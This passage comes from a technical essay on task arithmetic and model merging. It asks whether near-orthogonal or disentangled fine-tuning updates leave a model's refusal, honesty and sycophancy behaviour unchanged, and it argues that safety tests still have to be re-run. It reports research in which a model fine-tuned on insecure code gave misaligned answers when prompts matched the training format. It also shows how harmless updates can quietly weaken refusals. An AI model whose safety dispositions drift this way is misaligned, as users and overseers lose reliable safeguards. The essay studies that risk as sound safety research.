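Even linearized fine-tuning separates tasks only partly. Porrello and colleagues measured how strongly each linearized task vector acted on images from its own task and on images from the other tasks. Linearized fine-tuning separated the two groups much less clearly than their own method, which trains for disentanglement. A linearized model also takes two to three times as long to produce an output and needs about twice the memory to train, so most developers still fine-tune in the ordinary way.

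Task updates may interfere less in larger models. With ordinary fine-tuning, normalized accuracy rises from 76.5% for ViT-B/32 to 88.8% for ViT-L/14, and the range of scaling factors with a low disentanglement error widens. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that a model with more weights has to change each one less, which keeps it closer to the linear approximation. Accordingly, the lead of linearized fine-tuning in normalized accuracy shrinks from 8.9 points to 4.7. If the trend continued to today's language models, ordinary updates would interfere less than the CLIP results suggest. However, the evidence for language models in this work is limited to one small T5 model, which had a low-error region around its original weights for one pair of tasks, rating film reviews and answering questions.

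### A product of pre-training

Neural networks don't have this property automatically. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialized versions of the CLIP networks on the same eight tasks. The ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on single tasks averaged 48.5% accuracy, up from 5.3% before training, but adding their task vectors gave a model that scored 5.5%.

Even if a random network has to move much further to learn a task, that distance can't fully explain the interference. In a linear model, an update's effects on its own task and on other tasks grow in the same proportion, yet linearized fine-tuning from a random start also failed, falling from 27.8% for the specialists to 3.8% after addition. The researchers conclude that pre-training creates disentanglement.

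The kind of pre-training seems to matter too. In the addition experiment, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet's fixed set of labels reached a normalized accuracy of 52.2%, against 80.0% for one pre-trained on CLIP's pairs of images and text. But the ImageNet model also needed a newly trained output layer for each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

Nobody has yet explained how pre-training produces weight disentanglement. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), still lists this as an open question. This is a serious gap for safety. A model could plausibly learn to use separate weights for satellite photos and cars. But without a theory of what pre-training separates, there is no reason to assume that it separates tax advice from the willingness to refuse, so a developer would have to measure whether it does.

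### The elsewhere requirement goes almost unmeasured

The disentanglement error can't serve as that measurement, because both of its terms use only inputs from the two tasks' supports. It does capture some locality. For example, with α₂ = 0, it measures how often task 1's update alone changes the answers on task 2. The localization experiment has the same limit, since it compared only satellite photos and images of cars.

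Later theoretical work tends to state the elsewhere requirement and then drop it. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition, then a lemma that, in the linear approximation, a set of task vectors is disentangled if and only if each vector has zero effect on the other tasks' inputs. The toy model is a counterexample, because it is linear and meets this condition, yet both updates change its response to the theft request. The lemma is correct only if we ignore inputs that belong to none of the tasks. That is reasonable for someone merging eight image classifiers, but a safety argument depends on those inputs.

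Liu, Yin and colleagues address inputs outside every task, but by analogy and without an experiment. They explain disentanglement by assuming that different tasks use different internal features, so that recognising cars and reading digits rely on separate parts of each layer. They argue that an input from outside "should ideally not rely on the specialized features of any task", and so no task vector should affect it. They also acknowledge that distinct tasks often share features in practice. In the toy model, the updates affect the theft request because it shares a feature with each task. Real harmful requests are likely to share features with ordinary tasks too, because answering a request for malware draws on much the same knowledge as answering a request for ordinary software.

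They also describe a normalized accuracy of 100% or more as ideal disentanglement achieved in practice. That claim is too strong even for the eight tasks, since a merged model can match the specialists' accuracy while getting different images right. Normalized accuracy also doesn't measure how the merged model behaves outside those tasks.

The subtraction experiments come closer to a test because they include a control task, ImageNet. The researchers allowed each model to lose up to 5% of its original ImageNet accuracy. For ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 60.8% with linearized fine-tuning. Because the rule capped these losses in advance, the informative difference is on the target tasks. With nearly the same ImageNet loss, subtracting linearized vectors lowered target accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors, so the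 linearized vectors were more selective.

A better way to test the requirement that an update have no effect elsewhere is to apply one ordinary update at full strength and check a task it wasn't meant to affect. ViT-B/32 fails this test badly. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, it dropped 15 points on ImageNet.

Researchers could fill the gap by adding a third term to the disentanglement error, for inputs E from outside every support:

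Pr over E [f(x; θ₀) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)]

This would be easy to compute once someone had chosen E, but choosing E is hard because "everything else" includes every request a user might ever send.

### Honesty and sycophancy have no support of their own

Even if a future experiment found that the elsewhere requirement held very well, the argument for skipping safety tests would still hold only if each safety disposition had a support separate from those of the skills that developers want to update.

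The definition rules out overlapping supports because they could make the own-task requirement impossible to meet. If an input x belonged to both D₁ and D₂, the merged model's output on x would have to equal both f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) and f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), which is possible only if the two updates happen to produce the same output on x.

If honesty is treated as a task, its support includes every tax question. The tax update should make the answer to a tax question more accurate, and the honesty update should make the model admit when it isn't sure. A good merged model would do both, so its answer would differ from what either update produces alone. That is a failure of disentanglement under the definition, so a developer shouldn't want a low disentanglement error here.

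Sycophancy fits the definition even less well. A tester might check for it by submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the assistant's verdicts. Sycophancy is a difference in how the assistant judges the two, so neither prompt belongs to it by itself.

Even a perfectly local update can cause problems inside its intended domain, because locality only restricts what the update does outside it. A tax update could teach the assistant to praise every user's tax plan, however bad, without changing its answers on other subjects. The old sycophancy results would then remain valid only for those other subjects. For a disposition that can show on any input, the developer most needs new safety tests in the update's own domain, where locality does not limit what changes.

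Refusal is the most favourable case because harmful requests give it at least a rough support. But the edges of that support are blurred, as with the question about hiding income from the tax office. A model can also refuse too much, and that fault appears on harmless requests, outside the support. A user can also disguise a harmful request as a translation exercise or a piece of fiction, which places it in the support of another task.

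*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds overlap inside the models as well, between features that respond to harmful requests and features that track which language a text is in. In Llama and Qwen models, the two kinds of feature overlapped most in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, while they were further apart in Gemma models. This overlap makes it harder to assume that refusal occupies a part of the model that other updates will miss, though it doesn't prove that an update for, say, Thai would weaken refusals. The contrast with Gemma also suggests that whether other updates affect refusal depends on the model family.

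### Tying a disposition to a list of test inputs

The best reply is to choose a disposition's support instead of trying to find a natural one. A developer can define refusal as the model's behaviour on a fixed list of harmful prompts, and honesty as its behaviour on a fixed list of questions. Each list is finite, so "the update leaves this disposition unchanged" becomes a precise, checkable claim.

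*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) treats harmful output as a task for the model to forget. It derives a task vector from an uncensored Llama model and tests whether subtracting the vector reduces harmful output in models for other languages, including German, Japanese and Thai.

The reply is stronger than it may look, because the original safety case also rested on a finite set of tests. If the updated model gives the same outputs on all of those tests, the old evidence is as good for the new model as it was for the old one, even without a theory of which inputs involve honesty.

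Its most obvious drawback is that the developer must run the updated model on the whole list to see whether the outputs have changed, and the locality argument was meant to make those runs unnecessary. In the linear approximation, the developer could instead predict the change from stored gradients, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't stay within that approximation.

The list also has to represent what users will send. Liu, Qian and colleagues provide a bound that makes this precise for the linear approximation. Let Q be the test inputs and P the inputs that matter in use, and measure change as the average squared change in the model's output. Then

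change on P ≤ c × (change on Q) + b × ‖τ‖²

The coverage coefficient c is small when the weights that affect the outputs on P also strongly affect the outputs on Q. The leakage coefficient b measures how much the outputs on P change when the weights move in directions that the tests don't detect.

Suppose the refusal tests in the toy model contain only financial scams, but users ask for malware. The coding update changes no score on the tests, so the first term is zero. It raises the score of each malware request by 2, so the squared change is 4, the same as ‖τ‖². The leakage coefficient must therefore be at least 1, and the entire change comes through the term that the tests can't detect. To calculate b for a real model, a developer would need gradients for the requests that users will send, including kinds that no one has thought of yet.

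Random sampling doesn't require the gradients but gives a weaker guarantee. If the model's output hasn't changed on 1,000 harmful prompts drawn at random from real use, the developer can be 95% confident that it has changed on fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts. That still allows for about 3,000 changed outputs per million harmful requests. The calculation also fails for attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random and keep trying until one works.

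Safety tests for dispositions like honesty still have to be repeated. A good set of honesty tests has to include tax questions, and a tax update is supposed to change the answers to those, so the developer can't require identical outputs on them. Someone has to read the new answers and judge whether they are as honest as the old ones.

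## Do orthogonal task vectors leave each other's behaviour alone?

The angle between two task vectors doesn't determine what either one does to the model's outputs. Developers can compute the angle without running the model, which makes near-orthogonality a tempting substitute for testing. The argument for re-running only the tax tests depends on this substitution, because its second step assumes that near-orthogonal task vectors interfere little with each other.

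### What the angle leaves out

In the linear approximation, an update τ changes the model's output on input x by τ · ∇f(x; θ₀), the dot product of the update and the gradient for that input. No other task vector appears in this product, so the angle between the tax update and the coding update has no bearing on how the tax update changes the model's output on a harmful request.

A linear model with two weights shows how much the two quantities can differ. Its output is w · x, so the gradient is the input x and the approximation is exact. Suppose one safety test has the input (1, 1)/√2 and another has (1, −1)/√2.

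| Update | Change on (1, 1)/√2 | Change on (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |

Like the tax and coding updates in the first refusal example, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but move the output on the input (1, 1)/√2 in the same direction, here by the same amount. The update (1, 1) is far from orthogonal to (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71, but it doesn't change the output on the input (1, −1)/√2, while (1, 0) does.

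One could object that the tax update should be compared with the safety vector, the change that safety training made to the weights. There is something to this. In the linear approximation, gradient descent on safety examples x₁ to xₙ produces a weighted sum of their gradients:

s = β₁∇f(x₁; θ₀) + … + βₙ∇f(xₙ; θ₀)

The dot product of the tax update with s is therefore a weighted sum of the update's effects on the safety examples. If there is only one example, an update orthogonal to s can't affect it, but if there are several, the update can change them in ways that cancel in the sum. Suppose a request about weapons has the input (1, 0), a request about fraud has the input (0, 1), and safety training raises the refusal score of both by 1, so s = (1, 1). The update (−1, 1) is orthogonal to s, but it lowers the refusal score for weapons by 1 and raises the one for fraud by 1.

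If an update's dot product with s isn't zero, the update must change the output on at least one safety example, because the dot product is a weighted sum of the changes on each example. Those changes can cancel, so an update whose dot product is zero may still change the output on every example. This reasoning holds only roughly for real task vectors, since common optimisers rescale the gradients and LoRA restricts them.

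### Weighting directions by the inputs

A better measure has to take into account which directions the inputs use. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives one for a model in which only the last, linear layer is trained. Let φ(x) be the features that reach this layer, and let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the inputs of an old task. (This is the covariance matrix if the features average zero.) If the model fits the old task perfectly and an update Δ then changes the last layer, the squared-error loss on the old task rises by

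½ ΔᵀΣΔ = ½ × the average of (Δ · φ(x))²

Movement in a direction that the inputs use heavily is costly, and movement in a direction they never use is free. For two updates a and b, the cost expands to

½ (a + b)ᵀΣ(a + b) = ½ aᵀΣa + ½ bᵀΣb + aᵀΣb

The last term is the covariance-weighted version of the dot product a · b. For the single safety input (1, 1)/√2, every entry of Σ is 0.5, so the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a weighted product of 0.5 although their plain dot product is zero. Each update raises the loss by 0.25 when applied alone, and together they raise it by 1, twice the sum of the separate increases.

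If the weighted product of two updates is zero, their combined harm to the old task is the sum of their separate harms. The updates are then composable, but not necessarily local. An update a leaves the old task unaffected only if aᵀΣa is zero. This requirement is stricter, and Störk's condition for merging without loss applies it to every update on every other task.

Plain and weighted orthogonality coincide for every pair of updates only when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the inputs are spread equally across all directions. The plain angle then correctly measures the interaction between any two updates, but aᵀΣa is proportional to ‖a‖², so every update does damage whatever its direction, and none is local.

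Störk tested the formula on 160 random pairs of tasks, and for a linear layer the predicted and measured losses agreed to machine precision. In an experiment that merged classifiers for handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, covariance weighting gave a loss of 0.032, compared with 0.38 for ordinary geometry. In another test, two tasks required opposite changes in directions they shared. Ordinary training on the new task raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Confining the update to directions the old task didn't use protected the old task completely, but left the new task with a loss of 13.94. If tax advice and refusal conflict in this way, a perfectly local tax update would leave part of the tax task unlearned.

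These experiments are small, and the formula becomes less accurate when the whole network is trained, because the features change. In deeper networks, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting dropped to about 0.4. Störk also gives an exact version for any architecture. If a model has fully learned the old task with the usual cross-entropy loss, forgetting equals the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new output probabilities differ from the old ones, averaged over the old task's data. But computing this requires running the updated model on the old data, which amounts to re-testing it. For small updates, the Fisher information replaces Σ, and it helps explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

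### Near-zero cosines are the normal case

The baseline for a cosine between two task vectors is the cosine between two random directions, which typically has a size of about 1/√n in n dimensions. That is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions, 0.001 for a million and about 0.00001 for eight billion. In a language model with eight billion parameters, a cosine of 0.01 is therefore small but still about 900 times what chance would typically produce.

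In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and some questions about it. The cosine between two adapters, averaged over the layers, had a mean of 0.0066 across the 11,175 pairs and was between 0.004 and 0.013 for every pair. Most researchers would call all of these pairs near-orthogonal, but they are more similar than pairs of random adapters. The cosines of random adapters of the same shape have a standard deviation of only about 0.00002, so even the least similar trained pair was 192 standard deviations above zero.

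LoRA training itself also keeps the cosines between adapters low. An adapter's update to a weight matrix is a product BA, where A starts random. In this study, A projected inputs of 4,096 or more dimensions onto only eight directions, and each adapter started with a different random set of eight. Pulici and colleagues calculate that two adapters that received identical gradients would have a cosine of about 0.0018 if their A matrices stayed close to their starting values. Two adapters could therefore learn the same thing from the same data and still have nearly orthogonal updates.

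To a large extent, these adapters learned the same thing. When the prompt contained an article and a question about it, the adapter trained on that article did much better than the original model. In collections of 16 or more articles, a random adapter trained on another article achieved 82% of that improvement. Without the article in the prompt, the random adapter achieved only 2% of the matching adapter's improvement, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each adapter had stored some facts of its own, but all of them had also learned to answer questions from a supplied text. Part of this shared gain may come from familiarity with the prompt format, which was the same for every adapter, but it still counts against locality. Training on an article about economics changed how the model answered questions about history, and this effect was not apparent from the cosine of 0.0066.

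A simplified model shows how updates can share so much behaviour at such a small cosine. Suppose each update is the sum of a part common to all updates and a private part orthogonal to everything else. A cosine of 0.0066 then means that the common part has about 8% of the update's length, since √0.0066 ≈ 0.08. That can be enough to produce the shared behaviour if the model's outputs are sensitive to the common direction. Because the common parts all point the same way and the private parts don't, the common part would make up half of the squared length of the sum of 150 such updates. A company that ships many near-orthogonal updates could therefore build up a large shift, even though no two of the updates would look related.

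Near-orthogonal updates can also be added together with almost no loss of accuracy. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, report adapters for eight image tasks on seven separately pre-trained CLIP models. Adapters for the same task on different models had a mean cosine similarity of 0.0002. For each task, they added all seven adapters at full strength to each model. Average accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each model had only its own adapter. With only the other six models' adapters, accuracy was 59.9%, the same as with no adapter.

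The foreign adapters probably had so little effect because they were fitted to other models' internal coordinates, which makes them close to random directions for the model that received them. A company that keeps updating one assistant is in the situation Pulici and colleagues studied, where all the adapters belonged to the same model. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that orthogonality doesn't by itself imply a small effect on predictions, and they measured that effect separately.

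Cosines carry some information when compared with the right baseline. On the same CLIP model, two training runs on the same task had a mean cosine of 0.42, against 0.014 for runs on different tasks. The Wikipedia adapters also clustered by subject. About 71% of an adapter's nearest neighbours in weight space came from its own field, compared with 16% expected by chance. But when Pulici and colleagues substituted the nearest adapter in weight space for a missing one, it did no better than a random adapter, with or without the article in the prompt. They had only 30 test cases, so they couldn't rule out a sizeable advantage for the nearest adapter on the facts.

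### Does enforcing orthogonality help?

If overlap between directions causes interference, merging methods that handle directions more carefully should work better. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for separate subject areas on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and merged them in twos and threes. Plain averaging gave practically the same results as a method that averages the directions of the updates separately from their sizes. The angle between adapters and their degree of orthogonality only weakly predicted how well a merge worked. The researchers suggest that interference arises in nonlinear representations that the adapters share.

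This experiment is poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true. The merged Llama models answered about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%. In a separate check on three subject areas, Llama averaged 12.4% with a single adapter and 0.7% with none. Because nearly every merge failed, performance hardly varied, which left little for an angle to predict. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also describe their updates as nearly collinear, so they barely tested the orthogonal case.

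Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested this directly by forcing adapters to be orthogonal. They trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, one per visual concept, and merged them in pairs. Their method randomly assigns each output coordinate of a layer to one of the two adapters and blocks the other adapter there, so the two contributions are exactly orthogonal for every input. If orthogonality kept the concepts from interfering with each other, the merged model should have been better at showing both in one picture.

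Five raters compared 1,740 images from each method. They preferred plain addition to enforced orthogonality in 81.3% of cases, apparently mainly because blocking outputs makes the images worse. Ordinary dropout is a fairer comparison because it blocks just as many outputs but lets the adapters overlap. The raters preferred the orthogonal version to dropout 52.7% of the time, and its slightly better image quality may explain even that small lead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality alone may not be enough to separate concepts.

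The two-weight model suggests why. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) also act on separate coordinates, but the output on (1, 1)/√2 adds those coordinates together. Likewise, each layer of a deep network combines many coordinates from the layer before, so contributions that are orthogonal in one layer can mix in the next. The image experiment shows that orthogonality can hold exactly, for every input, without the benefit assumed in the skipped-tests argument, though it can't establish what happens to refusals.

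### Where reducing overlap does help

A stronger case for orthogonality comes from *Task Singular Vectors*, in which Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024) measure overlap in more detail than a single cosine allows. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's update as a sum of components σuvᵀ. Each component responds to an input pattern v by adding an output pattern u with strength σ. The cosine between two updates sums the overlaps between all their components, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel. Take these two updates:

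Δ₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

Δ₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ

Orthogonal task vectors can still interfere with each other. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are orthonormal, and v₁ and v₂ are too, then the updates u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ have cosine zero, although they use the same input and output directions. Their sum is 2u₁v₁ᵀ, so merging them doubles one component of the first update and erases the other.

Gargiulo and colleagues keep only the strongest components of each task's update, then adjust the patterns so that those of different tasks are orthogonal. These are the results for the smallest CLIP model with eight tasks, as a percentage of the specialists' accuracy:

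| Method | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 76.5 |
| Keeping only the strongest components | 75.2 |
| Making the patterns orthogonal | 82.6 |
| Both | 92.3 |

With the largest model, the combined method reached 97.0%. It worked best with a scaling factor of about 1, whereas adding unmodified task vectors at full strength made the models worse than they were before fine-tuning. Reducing this kind of overlap helps image classifiers share one set of weights.

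Singular vectors may succeed where the plain cosine fails because they contain information about inputs. In a linear layer, the gradient for each training example is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so the patterns v in an update come largely from the inputs it was trained on. If these patterns are orthogonal to another task's inputs, the update doesn't change the layer's output on that task. Making different tasks' patterns orthogonal to each other is therefore a rough way to approximate Störk's condition without any data.

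For the same reason, the method gives only limited support to a safety case. It separates the merged tasks from each other, and Gargiulo and colleagues measured accuracy only on those tasks. A harmful request can still contain the patterns for both tax and coding, even if those patterns are orthogonal. A developer could include a safety vector among the updates, but its patterns would represent only the harmful requests in its training data. The method also modifies the updates before adding them, so its success doesn't show that a developer can safely skip testing an unmodified tax update.

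### High overlap as a warning

Although a low cosine between two task vectors doesn't show that they leave each other's behaviour alone, a high one might still be a reason for concern. Zhang and colleagues cite work on image adapters by Shah and colleagues (2023), which indicates that highly aligned adapters merge poorly. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger body of evidence, from 22 merges across four families of language models. Seven were destructive, meaning that the average score on six benchmarks fell more than ten points below the base model's or that perplexity rose above 100. The other fifteen stayed within about a point of the base model or beat it.

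The researchers then checked which properties of the task vectors distinguished destructive merges from harmless ones. They scored each property by its AUC, the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen destructive merge than for a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three measures based on the size of the updates or of the differences between them scored 0.98 to 1.00. Two measures of how much the updates conflict in direction scored 0.08 and 0.25, so the destructive merges generally showed less conflict than the harmless ones.

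For two task vectors of equal length, the measure that scored 0.08 is essentially (1 − cosine)/2. Less conflict therefore means a higher cosine, and in this sample merges with a high cosine tended to be harmful. Part of the pattern comes from the four merges of three to eight models, which were all harmless and have higher conflict scores simply because they combine more models. Longer training could also explain some of it by making updates larger and, as in McClendon's reinforcement learning experiment, more aligned.

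Size can do damage without any change in the angle. One destructive merge combined the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, whose task vectors have a cosine of 0.26. Lee and colleagues multiplied the average of the two vectors by different factors before adding it to the base model:

| Factor | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.0 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 |
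| 1.0 | 28.8 |

The cosine is 0.26 throughout because rescaling vectors doesn't change the angle between them, but ½ ΔᵀΣΔ quadruples when an update doubles in size. When the researchers shrank the average to 2.2% of its length, the merged model scored the same as the base model but had gained almost nothing from the merge.

Merging closely aligned updates doesn't always lower performance either. Merging Tulu-3, a fine-tuned Llama model, with a further-trained version of itself raised the score from 59.3 to 64.5, even though their task vectors must have been closely aligned. Merging Qwen's coding model with its instruction-tuned version cut the average score from 68.1 to 39.3, and the reported statistics imply that those two task vectors were almost parallel. The updates in the Qwen pair were much larger than those in the Tulu-3 pair.

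Lee and colleagues base their warning score on how much the task vectors differ. After fixing a threshold, they correctly predicted the outcomes of twelve out of fourteen further merges. Both errors were destructive merges that they had predicted would be harmless, and one was the Qwen coding pair, whose vectors hardly differ. The total size of the updates would have separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones across all 22 merges, but the researchers found this only after seeing the results.

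None of the benchmarks tested safety, and Lee and colleagues call for separate safety evaluation of merged models before deployment. Developers could measure the size of an update to catch those likely to break the model outright. But this check can't show that a small update is safe, because even a slight change may make the model comply with a request it had only narrowly refused.

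## How much do two updates interact in the model's outputs?

Researchers can measure interference by running the merged model and looking at its outputs, rather than inferring it from the angle between the two updates. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues did this for small language models, comparing each merged model with a prediction built from the separate effects of its two updates. The mismatch depended on the pair of updates, the subject of the prompt and the prompt's format. A small mismatch is evidence that two updates compose, but it isn't evidence that either one is local.

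### The interaction ratio

The method takes one base model and two task vectors and mixes them in different amounts:

θ(α, β) = θ₀ + ατ₁ + βτ₂

α and β each take the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.2, forming a 7-by-7 grid of models. Setting α = β = 1 gives the ordinary merge. Models where α or β is zero contain at most one update, and the other 36 contain both.

The edges supply the prediction. Let z(α, β) be the model's logits for a prompt, which are the scores it gives every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.) If the two updates don't interact, the logits with both should be

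z(α, 0) + z(0, β) − z(0, 0)

If two updates don't interact, the combined model's logits should equal the original model's logits plus the change that each update makes alone. An update's effect needn't grow in proportion to its strength, but this prediction uses the effect measured at each strength, so any remaining mismatch comes from combining the updates.

To measure the mismatch, Zhu and colleagues convert the predicted logits into probabilities and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q through their average m:

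JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no word in common. The interaction ratio is then

average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, original)

Both averages run over 60 prompts and the 36 mixtures. The numerator measures how far the merged model is from the additive prediction, and the denominator measures how far the two updates have moved it from the original model.

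This example uses one prompt, one mixture and a vocabulary of two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". With two words, adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds. If one update halves the odds of "Sorry" and the other divides them by four, the predicted combined effect is to divide them by eight.

| Model | Odds of "Sorry" to "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
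| Update A only | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Update B only | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Both, predicted | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| Both, observed | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |

The observed and original distributions average to 0.5, so their divergence is 0.6931 − 0.5004 = 0.1927. The divergence between the observed and predicted distributions is about 0.0115. The interaction ratio is 0.0115 / 0.1927, or 5.9%.

A small divergence ratio can still mean a sizable miss, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. The observed probability is 13 percentage points from the prediction and 60 from the original, so the prediction misses by more than a fifth of the total change. Similarly, a ratio of 9% means a miss of roughly 30% of the total change.

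If the merged model had matched the prediction exactly, the ratio would have been zero, but the probability of "Sorry" would still have dropped from 80% to 33%.

Longer updates move the model further, which could make them look less additive whatever their direction. The researchers therefore rescaled all the task vectors to their median length. This makes pairs comparable, but the rescaled models did not come directly from training. Results at the original lengths were similar on code and instruction prompts.

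### Which updates interact, and on which prompts

Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safety responses, using 3,000 examples for each. Their main comparison holds the coding update fixed and asks whether it interacts more with the safety update than with the maths update. These are the averages for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, where "change" is the denominator of the ratio:

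| Prompts | Code+math: change | Code+math: ratio | Code+safety: change | Code+safety: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.140 | 2.5% | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Instructions | 0.063 | 1.7% | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Maths | 0.081 | 2.9% | 0.186 | 3.0% |
| Safety | 0.047 | 4.2% | 0.310 | 6.2% |

The code+safety ratio is higher by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on instruction prompts, but only by 0.1 on maths prompts. On maths prompts, the code+safety merge had about 2.4 times as much interaction as the other merge in absolute terms, but it had also moved about 2.3 times as far from the original model, so the two ratios are nearly equal.

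The researchers repeated the comparison with other models, and with full fine-tuning in place of LoRA. This table gives the code+safety ratio minus the code+math ratio, in percentage points:

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
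| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

For code and instruction prompts, the difference was positive in all three training runs in every column. It was also larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, which is discouraging because larger models lost less accuracy from merging in the CLIP experiments. But these are differences between two pairs of updates, so we can't conclude from them that larger models have more interaction overall.

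The pattern in the first four tasks could be an accident of those tasks, so Zhu and colleagues tested it on two more, summarization and translation. Before training the new adapters, they wrote down their prediction that each new task would have a high interaction ratio when paired with safety or instructions and a low one when paired with maths. All eight comparisons between a predicted high pair and a predicted low pair came out as expected when averaged over six groups of prompts.

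This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, because the pairs share adapters. The researchers calculate that a random relabelling of the tasks would do as well one time in twelve. The ordering also depended on the prompts: it held in every comparison on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but in only half of those on code prompts and three of the eight on maths prompts. So even a correct forecast of which pairs interact most on average can fail for a particular kind of input. Summaries computed from the weights or the training data failed to predict the new pairs, which is consistent with the poor record of angles as predictors.

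For scale, the researchers measured the ratio for the coding update in two reference cases. It was about 0.4% when the update was paired with a random direction of the same length, and 9.3% on code prompts when it was paired with another training run on the same coding task, slightly above the 8.5% for code+safety. They had expected the same-task pair to be near the bottom of the scale. Its ratio is high partly because two runs of one task move the model in much the same direction, so merging them moves it further that way than either run alone, and the outputs change nonlinearly along that path. Zhu and colleagues interpret the four values as showing that more closely related updates interact more. That interpretation requires coding to be more closely related to safety than to maths, which is not obvious.

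These results come from small models, with three training runs per adapter and 60 prompts per group. With only three runs, the differences would all be positive by chance one time in eight. The ratio covers only the first word of each response. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the interaction is largest there and shrinks 5- to 35-fold over the next 48 tokens, although the total change shrinks too. The first word may matter more than most in refusals, since a response that starts with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal. But neither study measured whether the merged models comply with harmful requests.

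### The same prompts in a different format

Language models usually receive requests inside a template, a fixed text that marks where the instruction begins and where the response should start. Zhu and colleagues presented the same 60 public coding problems in three ways and again compared code+safety with code+math:

| Format | Difference in ratio (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
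| Instruction template used in training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Chat template not used in training | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

They had predicted that the chat template would shrink the difference as well. A developer might naturally test a merged model only in the format used for fine-tuning, and could therefore miss the interaction. Unit tests of the generated code were also inconclusive. The difference in interaction was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and close to zero on another.

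Zhu attributes the drop in the interaction's share to growth in the total change. On these coding problems, the training template increased the merged model's total change about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the absolute interaction stayed the same or grew up to 2.5-fold. If an interaction of 0.002 doubled to 0.004 under the template, its share of the total change would still fall from 8% to about 1%. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect. Ordinary text of the same length, with no instruction in it, raised the interaction and the total change together.

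Even in the training template, the ratio rose as updates were added. With updates at full strength, it was 0.3% for two, 20% for four, and 82% for six. A company that tested its first few updates in this format could conclude that they don't interact, and then find that later ones do.

For locality, the denominator matters more because it includes what each update does by itself. On these prompts, the training template made that effect much easier to see. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides a behavioural example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, 22.3% were misaligned for a mixture with 20% insecure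 code. Formats close to the training data can thus reveal a side effect of one update even when they hide an interaction between two.

### Removing the interaction from a broken merge

If interaction is what ruins bad merges, removing it should repair them. Zhu tested this inside the network. At a given layer, each model represents a prompt as an internal state h, a long list of numbers. The interaction term at that layer is

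h(both updates) − h(A only) − h(B only) + h(original)

Subtracting the interaction term from the merged model's state leaves exactly the sum of the separate effects. In a working code+safety merge, this lowered the interaction ratio by about 19%, averaged over five layers. Removing the term early had almost no effect, because the later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its size.

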